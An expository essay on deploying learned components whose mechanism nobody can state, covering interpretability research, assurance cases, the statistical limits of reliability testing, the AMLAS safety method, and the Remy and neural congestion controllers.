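# Deploying learned codecs, rankers and protocols whose mechanism nobody can state

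## Learned components and what it means not to know their mechanism

A learned component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training or automated search instead of rules an engineer wrote by hand. Phones, networks, databases and websites all contain them. One compresses a photograph for sending, another decides how fast a computer puts data onto the network, and another orders search results. From outside, a learned component looks like any other. It takes in data and returns a result, and engineers can time it, count its errors and compare it with the method it replaced.

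Engineers often don't know a learned component's mechanism, meaning how it gets its results, in enough detail to predict what it will do in new conditions. A programmer who writes a sorting routine by hand can explain before running it why it must put any list in order, including lists nobody has tried. With a learned component, engineers see good results before they can explain them, and sometimes they never can.

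### How training produces a component

Many learned components are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own multipliers, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The multipliers and constants are called the network's weights. Training sets these weights, which determine what the network computes.

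Before training starts, the developers choose a structure (how many layers, how many units in each), a body of data, and an objective, which is a formula that scores the output. For an image codec, a matched encoder and decoder that compress a picture and restore it, the objective might combine the size of the compressed file with the difference between the restored picture and the original. The weights usually begin as random numbers. The training program runs some examples through the network, scores the results, and calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the score. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that improves the score and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. Backpropagation calculates the effects of all the weights at once. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains that this method made the computation for one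 such step proportional to the computation for running the network, which removed a bottleneck that had held back the whole field.

Automated search doesn't use the slopes. A program proposes a candidate design, measures or simulates how well it does, keeps it if it beats the last one, and varies it again. Remy, which designs rules for sending data over the internet, works this way. Both methods select only by score, and no step requires a person to find the result sensible.

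The makers of a learned component know its structure, objective, training data and exact weights, and how it behaved on the tests they ran. They can replay any single calculation line by line. But they do not know why these weights work, or under what conditions they stop working. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the first of these gaps in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

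The second gap is usually more pressing for anyone about to ship a component. An error rate is an average over a test set, so it applies only to inputs that resemble that set. This problem is worse in a closed loop, where a component's output changes the inputs it receives next. For example, a program that sends data faster fills network queues and then measures delays it caused. Recordings made with an older method may be a poor guide to the conditions the new one will create.

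### Four meanings of "unexplained"

People call a component unexplained in at least four different situations, and what would put the matter right differs from one to the next.

| Situation | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker keeps it secret | A search company knows its ranking formula and declines to print it | Disclosure |
| The rules are readable but too many to grasp | Remy produces a long table of plain instructions whose joint effect is hard to foresee | A shorter description that predicts the same behaviour |
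| The computation is visible but has no human account | Anyone with the file can repeat the arithmetic of a neural image codec, yet nobody can say what most of its weights are for | Research on the network itself |
| The design has an account that its makers did not publish | The DES cipher became a US standard in 1977 with fixed tables, and IBM kept back its rules for choosing them until 1994 | The designers' own notes |

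Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, which deals with spam filters, fraud detection, credit scoring and similar systems, offers an older division. It separates opacity into deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that arises from the nature and scale of machine learning. Technical illiteracy is a fact about the reader, so it can be set aside when the question is what the engineers who built the system know. The opacity of machine learning can then be divided further. A table of rules is hard to understand only because it has so many lines, each of which means something on its own ("if delays are rising, slow down"), whereas a single learned weight has no meaning by itself.

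The situations also overlap. A company may withhold the weights of a network that its own staff cannot explain, and an outsider who notices the secrecy may assume that the company has an explanation. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy but would not explain how the network works. When a design is public but its rationale is unpublished, somebody once had reasons for the design, but outsiders may be suspicious because they cannot tell whether those reasons were good.

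### What researchers can recover from a network

Interpretability is the study of what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Its clearest success concerns a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network with a single main layer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. At first the network memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

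Nanda and colleagues studied the network's weights and found a method for adding that nobody had given it. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, storing the number *a* as sin(*wa*) and cos(*wa*), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. Its middle stages use standard trigonometric identities to add the angles of the two inputs, *a* and *b*, which gives the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*). For every possible answer *c*, the last stage then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. The network does this at five different frequencies and sums the results, which reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

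The team tested this account by altering the network, since an explanation can fit the numbers without describing how the network works. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to the level of guessing, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. Replacing the network's outputs with the five-term formula that their account implied also reduced the error on unseen pairs. The account describes a mechanism in the full sense because it predicted how the network would behave once altered.

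Even so, Nanda and colleagues could describe only what went into the middle layer and what came out, not how the layer turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for a related network that adds modulo 59. They found that each unit in the layer contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles together approximate an integral whose exact value is the cosine the network needs. The finding held for another 150 networks. They also used it to bound the layer's error from the weights alone, without running every input.

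Yip and colleagues also apply a strict standard for understanding, based on how much work it takes to check an explanation. Someone who runs all 3,481 pairs through the network knows exactly what the layer does but, by this standard, understands nothing about how it does it. This distinction matters little in practice for modular addition, where checking every input takes little compute, but it matters for a codec because nobody can test it on every possible photograph.

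Explanations of small networks sometimes turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes clock addition. One team published an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations had missed part of the mechanism.

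As of late 2026, the mechanisms of large networks are much less well understood. Barez and colleagues write that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour, work poorly on new kinds of input, and are hard to scale to the most capable models. One widely used technique needs thousands of hours of processor time for a language model with nine billion weights, which is small by present standards. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers studying these mechanisms share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

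Learned mechanisms are hard to state partly because a single unit in a large network tends to respond to several unrelated things. To work around this, researchers train a second, simpler network to imitate a layer of the first, then use the imitation's features to explain the layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable such explanations are. They replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. At the worst layer, the score fell to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of imitation. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, it fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. Some of this instability comes from the models being explained. GPT-2, the oldest of them, changed its own prediction of the next word after 21% of the one-word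 swaps. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious problem, which is that several standard methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Some researchers are less pessimistic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), an October digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire has argued in an essay that the apparent disorder inside networks may follow a logic researchers have misread. His example was a unit in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats because it detected a V shape they share. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. But Potts also observes in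 *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and that they should be easier to study than living things.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to a codec or a traffic controller. Such components can be far smaller than a leading language model, which should help. But there is no reason to expect that what makes a photograph look good has a neat formula, as addition modulo 113 does. Barez and colleagues also note that researchers developed most current methods on language models, and that there are still few large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks, a type common in image processing.

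### Proofs, fallbacks and assurance cases

A person can know something exact about a network without knowing its mechanism. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an AI model, Astra, that had to adapt other networks using their weights. In one task, it established that certain units could never receive a negative input, whatever the photograph. The ReLUs in those units therefore never changed their inputs, so Astra could merge the units into one small linear calculation without testing it on data. All 70 attempts at this task passed. Across the whole study, Astra never ran the network in 570 of its 1,218 successes, according to two other AI models that reviewed the records.

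This kind of reasoning is close to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a component has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Testing cannot prove this. Ladner and Althoff point out that a bad input found in their synonym experiment shows that results can be at least that bad, but does not rule out worse ones. A proof can rule them out, but proofs become much harder to produce as components get larger, and the verification tools Ladner and Althoff used cannot yet handle a whole language model.

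Engineers can protect a system with less effort by adding a fallback, a simpler and well-understood method that takes over when the learned component fails or operates outside the range they tested. The fallback needs a trigger that someone has shown to work.

Safety engineers write assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) describes the usual structure, in which the argument starts from a main claim and its context and breaks the claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence such as a test report or a code review. Carmakers use assurance cases to show that they meet the functional safety standard for road vehicles. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists the US regulators for medicines and for road safety among the bodies that promote them. *A Methodology for Automating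 Assurance Case Generation* (2020) links poor safety documents to two British disasters of 1988, the Clapham rail crash and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

For example, the maker of an electric room heater might claim that, in a furnished room on household current, the grille never gets hot enough to scorch a curtain. The argument has two branches. A thermostat switches the heater off when the air reaches a set temperature, and if the thermostat sticks, a fuse melts and cuts the power. For the thermostat, the maker can cite the physics of its strip, whose two metals expand at different rates and bend it away from the contact. The maker can also cite a report on a strip that switched several thousand times without fault. For the fuse, the maker has a certificate from its supplier and a test in which someone jammed the thermostat and covered the grille with a towel.

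If the maker replaces the metal strip with a small neural network trained to keep the room steady on less electricity, the case can no longer rely on the strip's physics. The endurance test still counts as evidence, but it covers only the conditions the engineers tried, and the heater is a closed loop in which the network's outputs affect the temperatures it later measures. With so few inputs, it may be possible to prove that the network outputs "off" for every reading above a certain temperature. The branch about the fuse still holds because it never relied on how the thermostat worked, but it doesn't support a claim that the new heater saves electricity.

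Engineers and regulators disagree about whether a case like this is good enough without an explanation of how the network works. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI's opacity keeps it out of many financial and safety-critical uses, because developers cannot fully set the limits on its behaviour. In the heater, a fuse outside the network sets one of those limits.

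## Whether an assurance case needs an explanation of the mechanism

Aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems set the strictest precedent. Their engineers must understand almost completely how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes or reduces each one. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby describe this requirement as the dependability perspective and consider such understanding infeasible for systems that learn.

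In this tradition, engineers list the hazards, write safety requirements, and then write a specification of how each part should behave. The assurance case must justify three claims: the specification satisfies the requirements, the program satisfies the specification, and anything extra in the program, such as unused library functions, can do no harm. A trained network usually has no specification. Its developers supply examples and hope that a network that handles those will also handle similar inputs, so test results are almost the only evidence for the first two claims.

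Bloomfield and Rushby propose to trust such networks as little as possible and to surround them with guards, which are conventional components that check the system's behaviour as it runs and step in when a check fails. For example, a learned controller may fly a drone if ordinary navigation software checks that the drone stays inside its permitted airspace and can take over when it strays. The case then depends on the guard, much as the heater's case depended on its fuse. Guards can also check finished work, such as a schedule or a piece of code. If a trusted tool can verify the work, it does not matter how the learned program produced it.

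However, many guards need information about their surroundings. In a driverless car, a guard can compare each planned manoeuvre with a model of the road, but another network builds that model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber car that killed a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds its software classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, and never determined where she was heading. A guard using the same model would have had the same problem. Simple radar with emergency braking doesn't need the model, but it brakes abruptly and misses some kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest layers, as in a nuclear plant, where a limitation system usually corrects a fault before the shutdown system has to act. In a car, a second learned system could make emergency braking rare, while the safety claim would still depend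 on the emergency brake.

For systems that pose no immediate threat to life, they relax the standard and accept that statistical testing might provide enough assurance, particularly alongside careful selection of training data and checks during operation. A photo codec or a search ranker is closer to such systems than a flight control system is.

### How much testing can show

If a component fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). Testers who see no failures in *t* hours can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that gave this result less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*rt*) to 0.05 shows that they need about 3/*r* hours without a failure to reject a rate of *r*.

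| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

An ordinary company can reach the first target. The last is the usual requirement for the most critical systems on airliners, and no test programme can reach it.

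Two papers from 1993 established this limit for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli treated the program as a black box, where testers supply inputs and check outputs without looking inside. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

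Butler and Finelli also examined two ways round the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to data from six programs and found that exposing the last bug that had to be fixed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. The other is to have separate teams write several versions and combine their outputs by voting. If three versions run once a second, each fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be as high as about one in 100. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

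The same doubt applies to pairs of networks, since some inputs are hard for any network. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which another car threw a pedestrian under a driverless car, and they ask whether any training set would have included such a scene.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with the tester's prior beliefs, to examine the limit. A tester who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees *t*₀ hours without failure should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 such hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the tester can be 95% sure of only the next 53. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 115,000 years of testing for a billion-hour target is based on these even odds, so it is about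 a third of the figure in the table.

The Bayesian version also shows how understanding the mechanism helps. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can run the system for only a thousand. The test barely helps, because the tester must essentially have believed in the million hours beforehand. A sound account of the design can justify such a belief. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if conventional methods make engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults, a failure-free test makes it likely that the system will then run without failure for ten times as long as the test. A system that must run for 100,000 hours in its first year therefore needs only 10,000 hours of testing, and its record in service supports the next year's claim. They warn that this benefit may not extend to learned components. The argument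 for knowing the mechanism, when the claim is very demanding, is therefore that testing alone would take too long.

Even a large number of failure-free hours is evidence only about the conditions in which the component ran. Littlewood and Strigini point out that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Running a codec on holiday photographs for 30,000 hours doesn't establish its reliability on X-rays. In a closed loop, hours spent on old recordings are also weak evidence.

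Retraining also resets the count of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini say that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by an unlimited amount, and that engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without trouble. They were discussing hand-written software, and retraining is a harder case because it can change every weight at once. A company that retrains every month gets about 730 hours from each copy of a version, or 730,000 hours from 1,000 copies. If those hours are free of failures, and somebody would have noticed any failure, they are enough to rule out a failure rate above about four in a million per hour.

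That proviso has become more important as computing has become cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and wrote that simulation now allows far more extensive tests, which shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides whether each output is correct. They also explained that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it, correcting readers who thought they had proposed a fixed number. Butler and Finelli had already found that a program that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing if each input could be tested in a tenth of a second, while a flight control program would need over a million years.

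### The argument from medicine

The best-known argument against requiring a mechanism comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century although how it works is still uncertain. Proponents of this argument hold that careful trials matter more than a satisfying theory, and that theories have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that it did not.

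They add that nobody holds human experts to the proposed standard. Doctors often cannot explain how they weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and history, and an equally qualified colleague may decide differently. The reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones they acted on. If a hospital rejects an accurate network for a less accurate model that staff can follow, some patients will go undiagnosed.

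The history of medicine shows that people can establish a benefit without knowing its cause, and that a plausible explanation is no substitute for a test. But trials support fairly modest claims about rare harms. By the 3/*r* rule, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular serious reaction, the trial rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. That limit may be acceptable for a drug that treats a dangerous disease, but it would be useless for a flight control system. Unlike aspirin, which stays the same compound, a network may also change with the next update.

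Critics and defenders of black boxes draw different lessons from a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospitals' records, because staff usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Critics treat the case as a reason to use models that doctors can read and correct. Defenders reply that the network predicted what it was trained to predict, and that the error would lie in using its predictions to decide who needs care. They would restrict each system to the exact task it was validated for in trials and keep auditing it in use.

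That restriction is sensible, but somebody has to know when a new use differs from the old one. If a hospital used the scores to send asthmatic patients home, it would remove the treatment that had made the scores correct. Staff could not foresee this from the network's accuracy on past records, but they could if they knew that it counts asthma as a sign of safety, even if they didn't understand the rest of its mechanism.

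Matching human performance is also a demanding standard. Human drivers in the US have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show by testing alone that its driverless car is no worse. The public may want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although all traffic there causes about 3,200.

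Some ethicists argue that an interpretable medical system may help patients more than a slightly more accurate one, because a doctor has to make sense of the output and act on it. This argument depends on someone interpreting the output before it takes effect. No one does that with a congestion controller, where the person who most needs an explanation is the engineer trying to find a fault.

### Whether a readable model would do as well

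Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to understand, especially for structured data, where each input already has a meaning, such as a person's age. Much of this dispute rests on that assumption. One of the paper's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet Rudin reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict equally well. With that many inputs, if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

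Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by reading its models, which exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

Rudin objects to keeping a black box and attaching a second model to explain it, because an explanation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are. Some explanations also leave out the important part. In one example, maps meant to show which parts of an image a classifier used were almost identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Citing such a map in an assurance case does not explain the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues obtained plausible explanations from untrained networks, which supports the same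 conclusion.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the rule Rudin would apply to decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Under it, nobody could use a black box without proving that no interpretable model comes close to its accuracy. In practice this would nearly ban black boxes, since failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, whereas a single pixel or sound sample means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. For codecs and traffic controllers, the hand-written method that the learned one would replace is often a readable alternative, and engineers can measure the difference in performance between the two. Rudin's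 argument is a good reason to keep the older method if the difference is small, but it is much weaker if the difference is large, although the older method may still be useful as a fallback.

### A safety case in six stages

With AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, a team can build an assurance case for a learned component without explaining the network. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a network that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. Each stage of the method produces evidence and part of the written argument, and after a poor result the team may have to return to an earlier stage.

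| Stage | What the developers must show | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component, and in what surroundings | Detect any sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a non-existent sign in under 1% of frames, and place signs to within 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable targets for the network capture those safety requirements | Score at least 0.90 on a combined measure of finding and placing signs, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage |
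| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough | Remove German signs that do not apply on British roads, and add synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | That the type of network and the training method suit the targets | Start from a network used in an autonomous truck, log each decision, and choose the candidate with the best balance of missed and false signs |
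| 5. Verification | That the network meets its targets on data kept apart from development | Test awkward combinations, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign, and prove that fog below a set level cannot change the classification of the test images |
| 6. Deployment | That the network still meets its targets in the real system, and that monitoring will catch broken assumptions | Repeat the tests after storing the weights less precisely to suit the car's computer |

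None of the stages requires an explanation of how the network recognises a stop sign. The proof in the fifth stage establishes limits on the network's behaviour without explaining why the network behaves that way. Paterson and colleagues note that such proofs do not yet scale to many networks used in industry.

An explanation of the mechanism would be most useful in the second stage, when experts list the conditions that they know or expect might cause the network trouble. The network may be sensitive to something they would never think of. Bloomfield and Rushby cite experiments in which small stickers on traffic signs made a classifier misread the signs. An omission from the list also affects later stages, because the team uses the same list to judge whether its data are complete and to design its monitors.

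The targets in the example are modest enough to test, but meeting them would not make a car safe by itself. At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames would mean about one every three seconds. The car's other software has to combine many frames before it acts, which helps only if the errors vary from frame to frame. An advertising board that resembles a stop sign in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. This is the problem of shared failures that Butler and Finelli found in programs that vote on a result.

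Bloomfield and Rushby had considered similar methods for the networks that perceive a car's surroundings. They welcomed them as good practice but said the methods did not yet provide an adequate basis for assurance. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that their own method leaves unclear how to define precise targets, how to justify the choice of data on safety grounds, and how to check that the evidence stays valid throughout a component's life.

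Researchers have nevertheless applied AMLAS to systems that recommend doses for sepsis patients, brake for pedestrians in an emergency, send wildfire alerts and help doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once the cancer tool was in use, the team assessing it found that it could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. The original analysis had missed this hazard, and the team had to reassess the hazards it had identified in the first stage.

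## Remy and learned congestion control

Congestion control is the part of a computer's networking software that decides when to send each packet, a small unit of data. When packets reach a link faster than it can carry them, they wait in a queue, and when the queue is full, the router discards packets. A long queue delays everyone who shares the link, so a video call can stutter because someone else in the house is uploading a film.

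The sender cannot measure the queue directly, so it infers the state of the network from acknowledgements, the short messages a receiver returns as packets arrive. These show which packets were lost and how long the round trip took. Most senders limit themselves with a congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data they allow in transit, and a larger window lets them send faster.

Engineers have written many such controllers by hand for TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and much other traffic. NewReno widens the window a little on each round trip and halves it when packets are lost. Cubic, the Linux default, also responds to lost packets but widens the window along a cubic curve over time. Compound, which Windows used by default in 2013, responds to delay as well as loss. All of them work in a closed loop, in which each sender affects the delays and losses that it and the others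 measure.

### How Remy builds its rules

Winstein and Balakrishnan (2013), in *TCP ex Machina*, gave the design work to a program called Remy. The human designer supplies a range of networks, a model of when people start and stop sending, and an objective. For their general-purpose controllers, Winstein and Balakrishnan assumed up to 16 senders sharing a link of 10 to 20 megabits per second (Mbps), with round trips of 100 to 200 milliseconds. Each sender's score was

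log(throughput) − δ × log(delay)

where throughput is the rate at which its data arrives and δ sets how much delay matters. Because of the logarithm, doubling one sender's throughput only just makes up for halving another's, so the total is highest when senders share the link evenly.

A controller that Remy produces is called a RemyCC. It keeps three numbers and updates them whenever an acknowledgement arrives:

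- a running average of the gaps between acknowledgements
- a running average of the gaps between the times at which it sent the packets they confirm
- the latest round-trip time divided by the shortest so far on that connection

If acknowledgements come back further apart than the packets went out, a queue is probably building up. Winstein and Balakrishnan deliberately left packet loss, TCP's usual congestion signal, out of Remy's inputs because some links lose packets at random when there is no congestion.

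Each rule covers a block of possible values for the three numbers and specifies what to do there. It gives a number by which to multiply the window, an amount to add to it, and a minimum wait before the next packet. Remy finds the rules by automated search:

1. It starts with one rule that covers every situation.
2. It draws at least 16 networks at random from the designer's ranges and simulates 100 seconds on each, with every sender following the current rules.
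3. It takes the rule that senders use most, tries about 100 variations of its action on the same networks, and keeps the best. It repeats this until no variation helps, then moves to the next most-used rule.
4. After every four passes through the rules, it splits the most-used rule in two along each of the three numbers. This makes eight smaller rules, which start with the same action and which the search can then improve separately.

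The splitting produces the most detailed rules for the situations that come up most often. In step 3, Remy gives each variation to all the senders at once. If it improved one sender while holding the others fixed, that sender would always benefit from sending more, and the search would end with every sender flooding the network. Remy produced tables of 162 to 204 rules after a few hours on a large server. A RemyCC does no further learning once it is in use.

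### Results inside and outside the design range

The main test had eight senders on a simulated 15 Mbps link with a round trip of 150 milliseconds. The senders transferred files averaging 100 kilobytes, with pauses of about half a second. Winstein and Balakrishnan ran it in ns-2, a network simulator that other people had written long before Remy.

| Compared with | RemyCC's median throughput | RemyCC's median queueing delay |
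|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 1.7 times as high | 3.4 times lower |
| Compound | 2.1 times as high | 2.7 times lower |
| NewReno | 2.6 times as high | 2.2 times lower |
| XCP, which needs help from routers | 1.4 times as high | 4.3 times lower |

The link's speed and round-trip time were within the ranges Remy had been given. To see what happened outside such ranges, Winstein and Balakrishnan built one RemyCC for a link of exactly 15 Mbps and another for links from 4.7 to 47 Mbps. The first did best at 15 Mbps but got worse quickly at higher or lower speeds. The second beat Cubic with router support over almost its whole range, but also got worse outside it.

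The decline was sometimes gentle. On recordings from mobile networks, whose speeds varied between 0 and 50 Mbps, the general-purpose rules still narrowly beat the other schemes when four senders shared the link, but their advantage shrank with more senders. In a simulated data centre, a RemyCC designed for that setting matched the average throughput of DCTCP, a hand-written protocol already in use, but its average round trip took 34 milliseconds, compared with 7.5 for DCTCP. DCTCP benefited from routers that mark packets when a queue grows.

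Winstein and Balakrishnan wrote of Remy's controllers that "we do not yet understand clearly why they work". They had tried to write a better one themselves and failed. In a Q&A published with their paper, they said they suspected that combining a window with a minimum wait between packets helped a lot, but that they would have to trace the execution of more than 150 rules to find out.

Winstein and Balakrishnan also argued that hand-written TCP is hard to explain in a different way. Its rules are simple, but nobody can easily describe how a large group of senders following them will behave, or what goal they serve as connections come and go. Remy's rules are complicated, but its assumptions and goal are explicit. This is a reasonable defence, because congestion depends on all the senders together. But an engineer cannot tell from a stated goal what the rules will do on a network outside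 the assumptions. Winstein and Balakrishnan admitted that they could predict this only by exhaustive testing, and they did not know whether a RemyCC would fail catastrophically.

### The debate of 2013

On 19 July 2013, Winstein asked for comments on Remy in *TCP ex Machina*, a thread on the network design mailing list end2end-interest. He described the work as academic research in simulation, and did not expect anybody to want it, even in a data centre with a single owner, without a real implementation and an understanding of how the rules worked. The next day, on a list about bulk file transfer, Larry Dunn (2013), in *Re: Remy*, preferred to "wait and see" how it did on a real network. Dunn suspected that the gains would often be smaller than the graphs suggested, because Remy's advantage shrank once its designers allowed for competing traffic that fills the queues.

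Jon Crowcroft liked the idea but thought that Remy needed more work on fairness and might be overfitting, with rules that suited the test networks too closely. The team's published answer on overfitting was "Probably not", because it could generate as many new random networks as it liked and had designed the rules in one simulator and tested them in another. This addresses overfitting to particular examples, but both simulators might still differ from real networks in the same way. Winstein and Balakrishnan agreed that only a real network could settle the question.

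Detlef Bosau was the most persistent critic. Balakrishnan said that the team had tried other signals and these three had worked best, but that explaining why was "trickier". Bosau replied that this was the problem. Delays change because of congestion, but also because a wireless link changes its data rate (sometimes every two milliseconds) or because users and software behave differently. A sender that treats longer delays as a sign of congestion is assuming one of many possible causes. Bosau had spent years trying to detect congestion from delays and had concluded that it could not be done.

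He also objected that Remy finds the best settings for a perfectly repeatable scenario, and that these may no longer be best when something outside the designer's control changes. Elsewhere in the thread Bosau called the work "a numeric gimmick with no practical relevance". Daniel Havey, whom Bosau quoted with approval, thought internet conditions were too varied for a single centrally calculated controller.

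Bosau's argument about delays applies equally to Vegas, a hand-written controller that relies on delays, so it is not really an argument against automated design. Crowcroft rejected the argument and called inference from the endpoints a perfectly good statistical technique. The worry about repeatable scenarios is more serious for Remy, and the results outside the design range support it.

Winstein replied, in a message Crowcroft quoted, that he was not convinced either that Remy's controllers would work everywhere, but that no existing controller did. Controllers that react to missing packets do badly when routers have very long queues or when links lose packets at random. Winstein invited Bosau to use Remy to look for a set of networks for which it could not produce an acceptable controller. Crowcroft expected this to be hard. He wrote that a malicious network designer could conceivably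 defeat any evolved controller, but would not stay employed for long.

An assurance case would require the maker to look for such failures. Researchers have since automated the search, and the conditions they find can arise without a malicious designer.

A 2014 follow-up study on the "learnability" of congestion control described a RemyCC that beat Cubic running with router support across a thousandfold range of link speeds. A controller designed for a broad range could therefore still be competitive, at least in simulation. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) still listed Remy among the schemes that exist as simulation models, which suggests that no RemyCC ever became a product.

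### Neural controllers

Later designers replaced the table of rules with a neural network. They mostly trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. In Orca, ordinary hand-written TCP reacts to each acknowledgement, and such a network adjusts the window from time to time. Sage was trained on recordings of hand-written controllers, including Cubic and Vegas, and takes 69 measurements as input.

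Mazilu and colleagues compared Orca, Sage and a third neural controller, Astraea, with two hand-written controllers, Cubic and BBR. BBR estimates the speed of the link and the shortest possible round trip. They ran 6,270 data flows over 404 hours on emulated networks, where real networking software sends packets over artificial links. The learned controllers could fill a link while mostly keeping delays low, but they used the available bandwidth less well than the hand-written ones when round-trip times fluctuated.

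Fairness was another weakness. When two Orca flows shared a link with a moderate queue, one typically took at least twice as much bandwidth as the other, although Orca's designers had credited its scoring formula and the underlying TCP rules with making it fair. Astraea shared links fairly for round trips of 10 to 140 milliseconds, the range it was trained on, and less fairly from 160 milliseconds upwards. Mazilu and colleagues also noticed that the code Astraea's designers had released configured the test links to divide capacity fairly regardless of the controller, which would have made Astraea look fairer.

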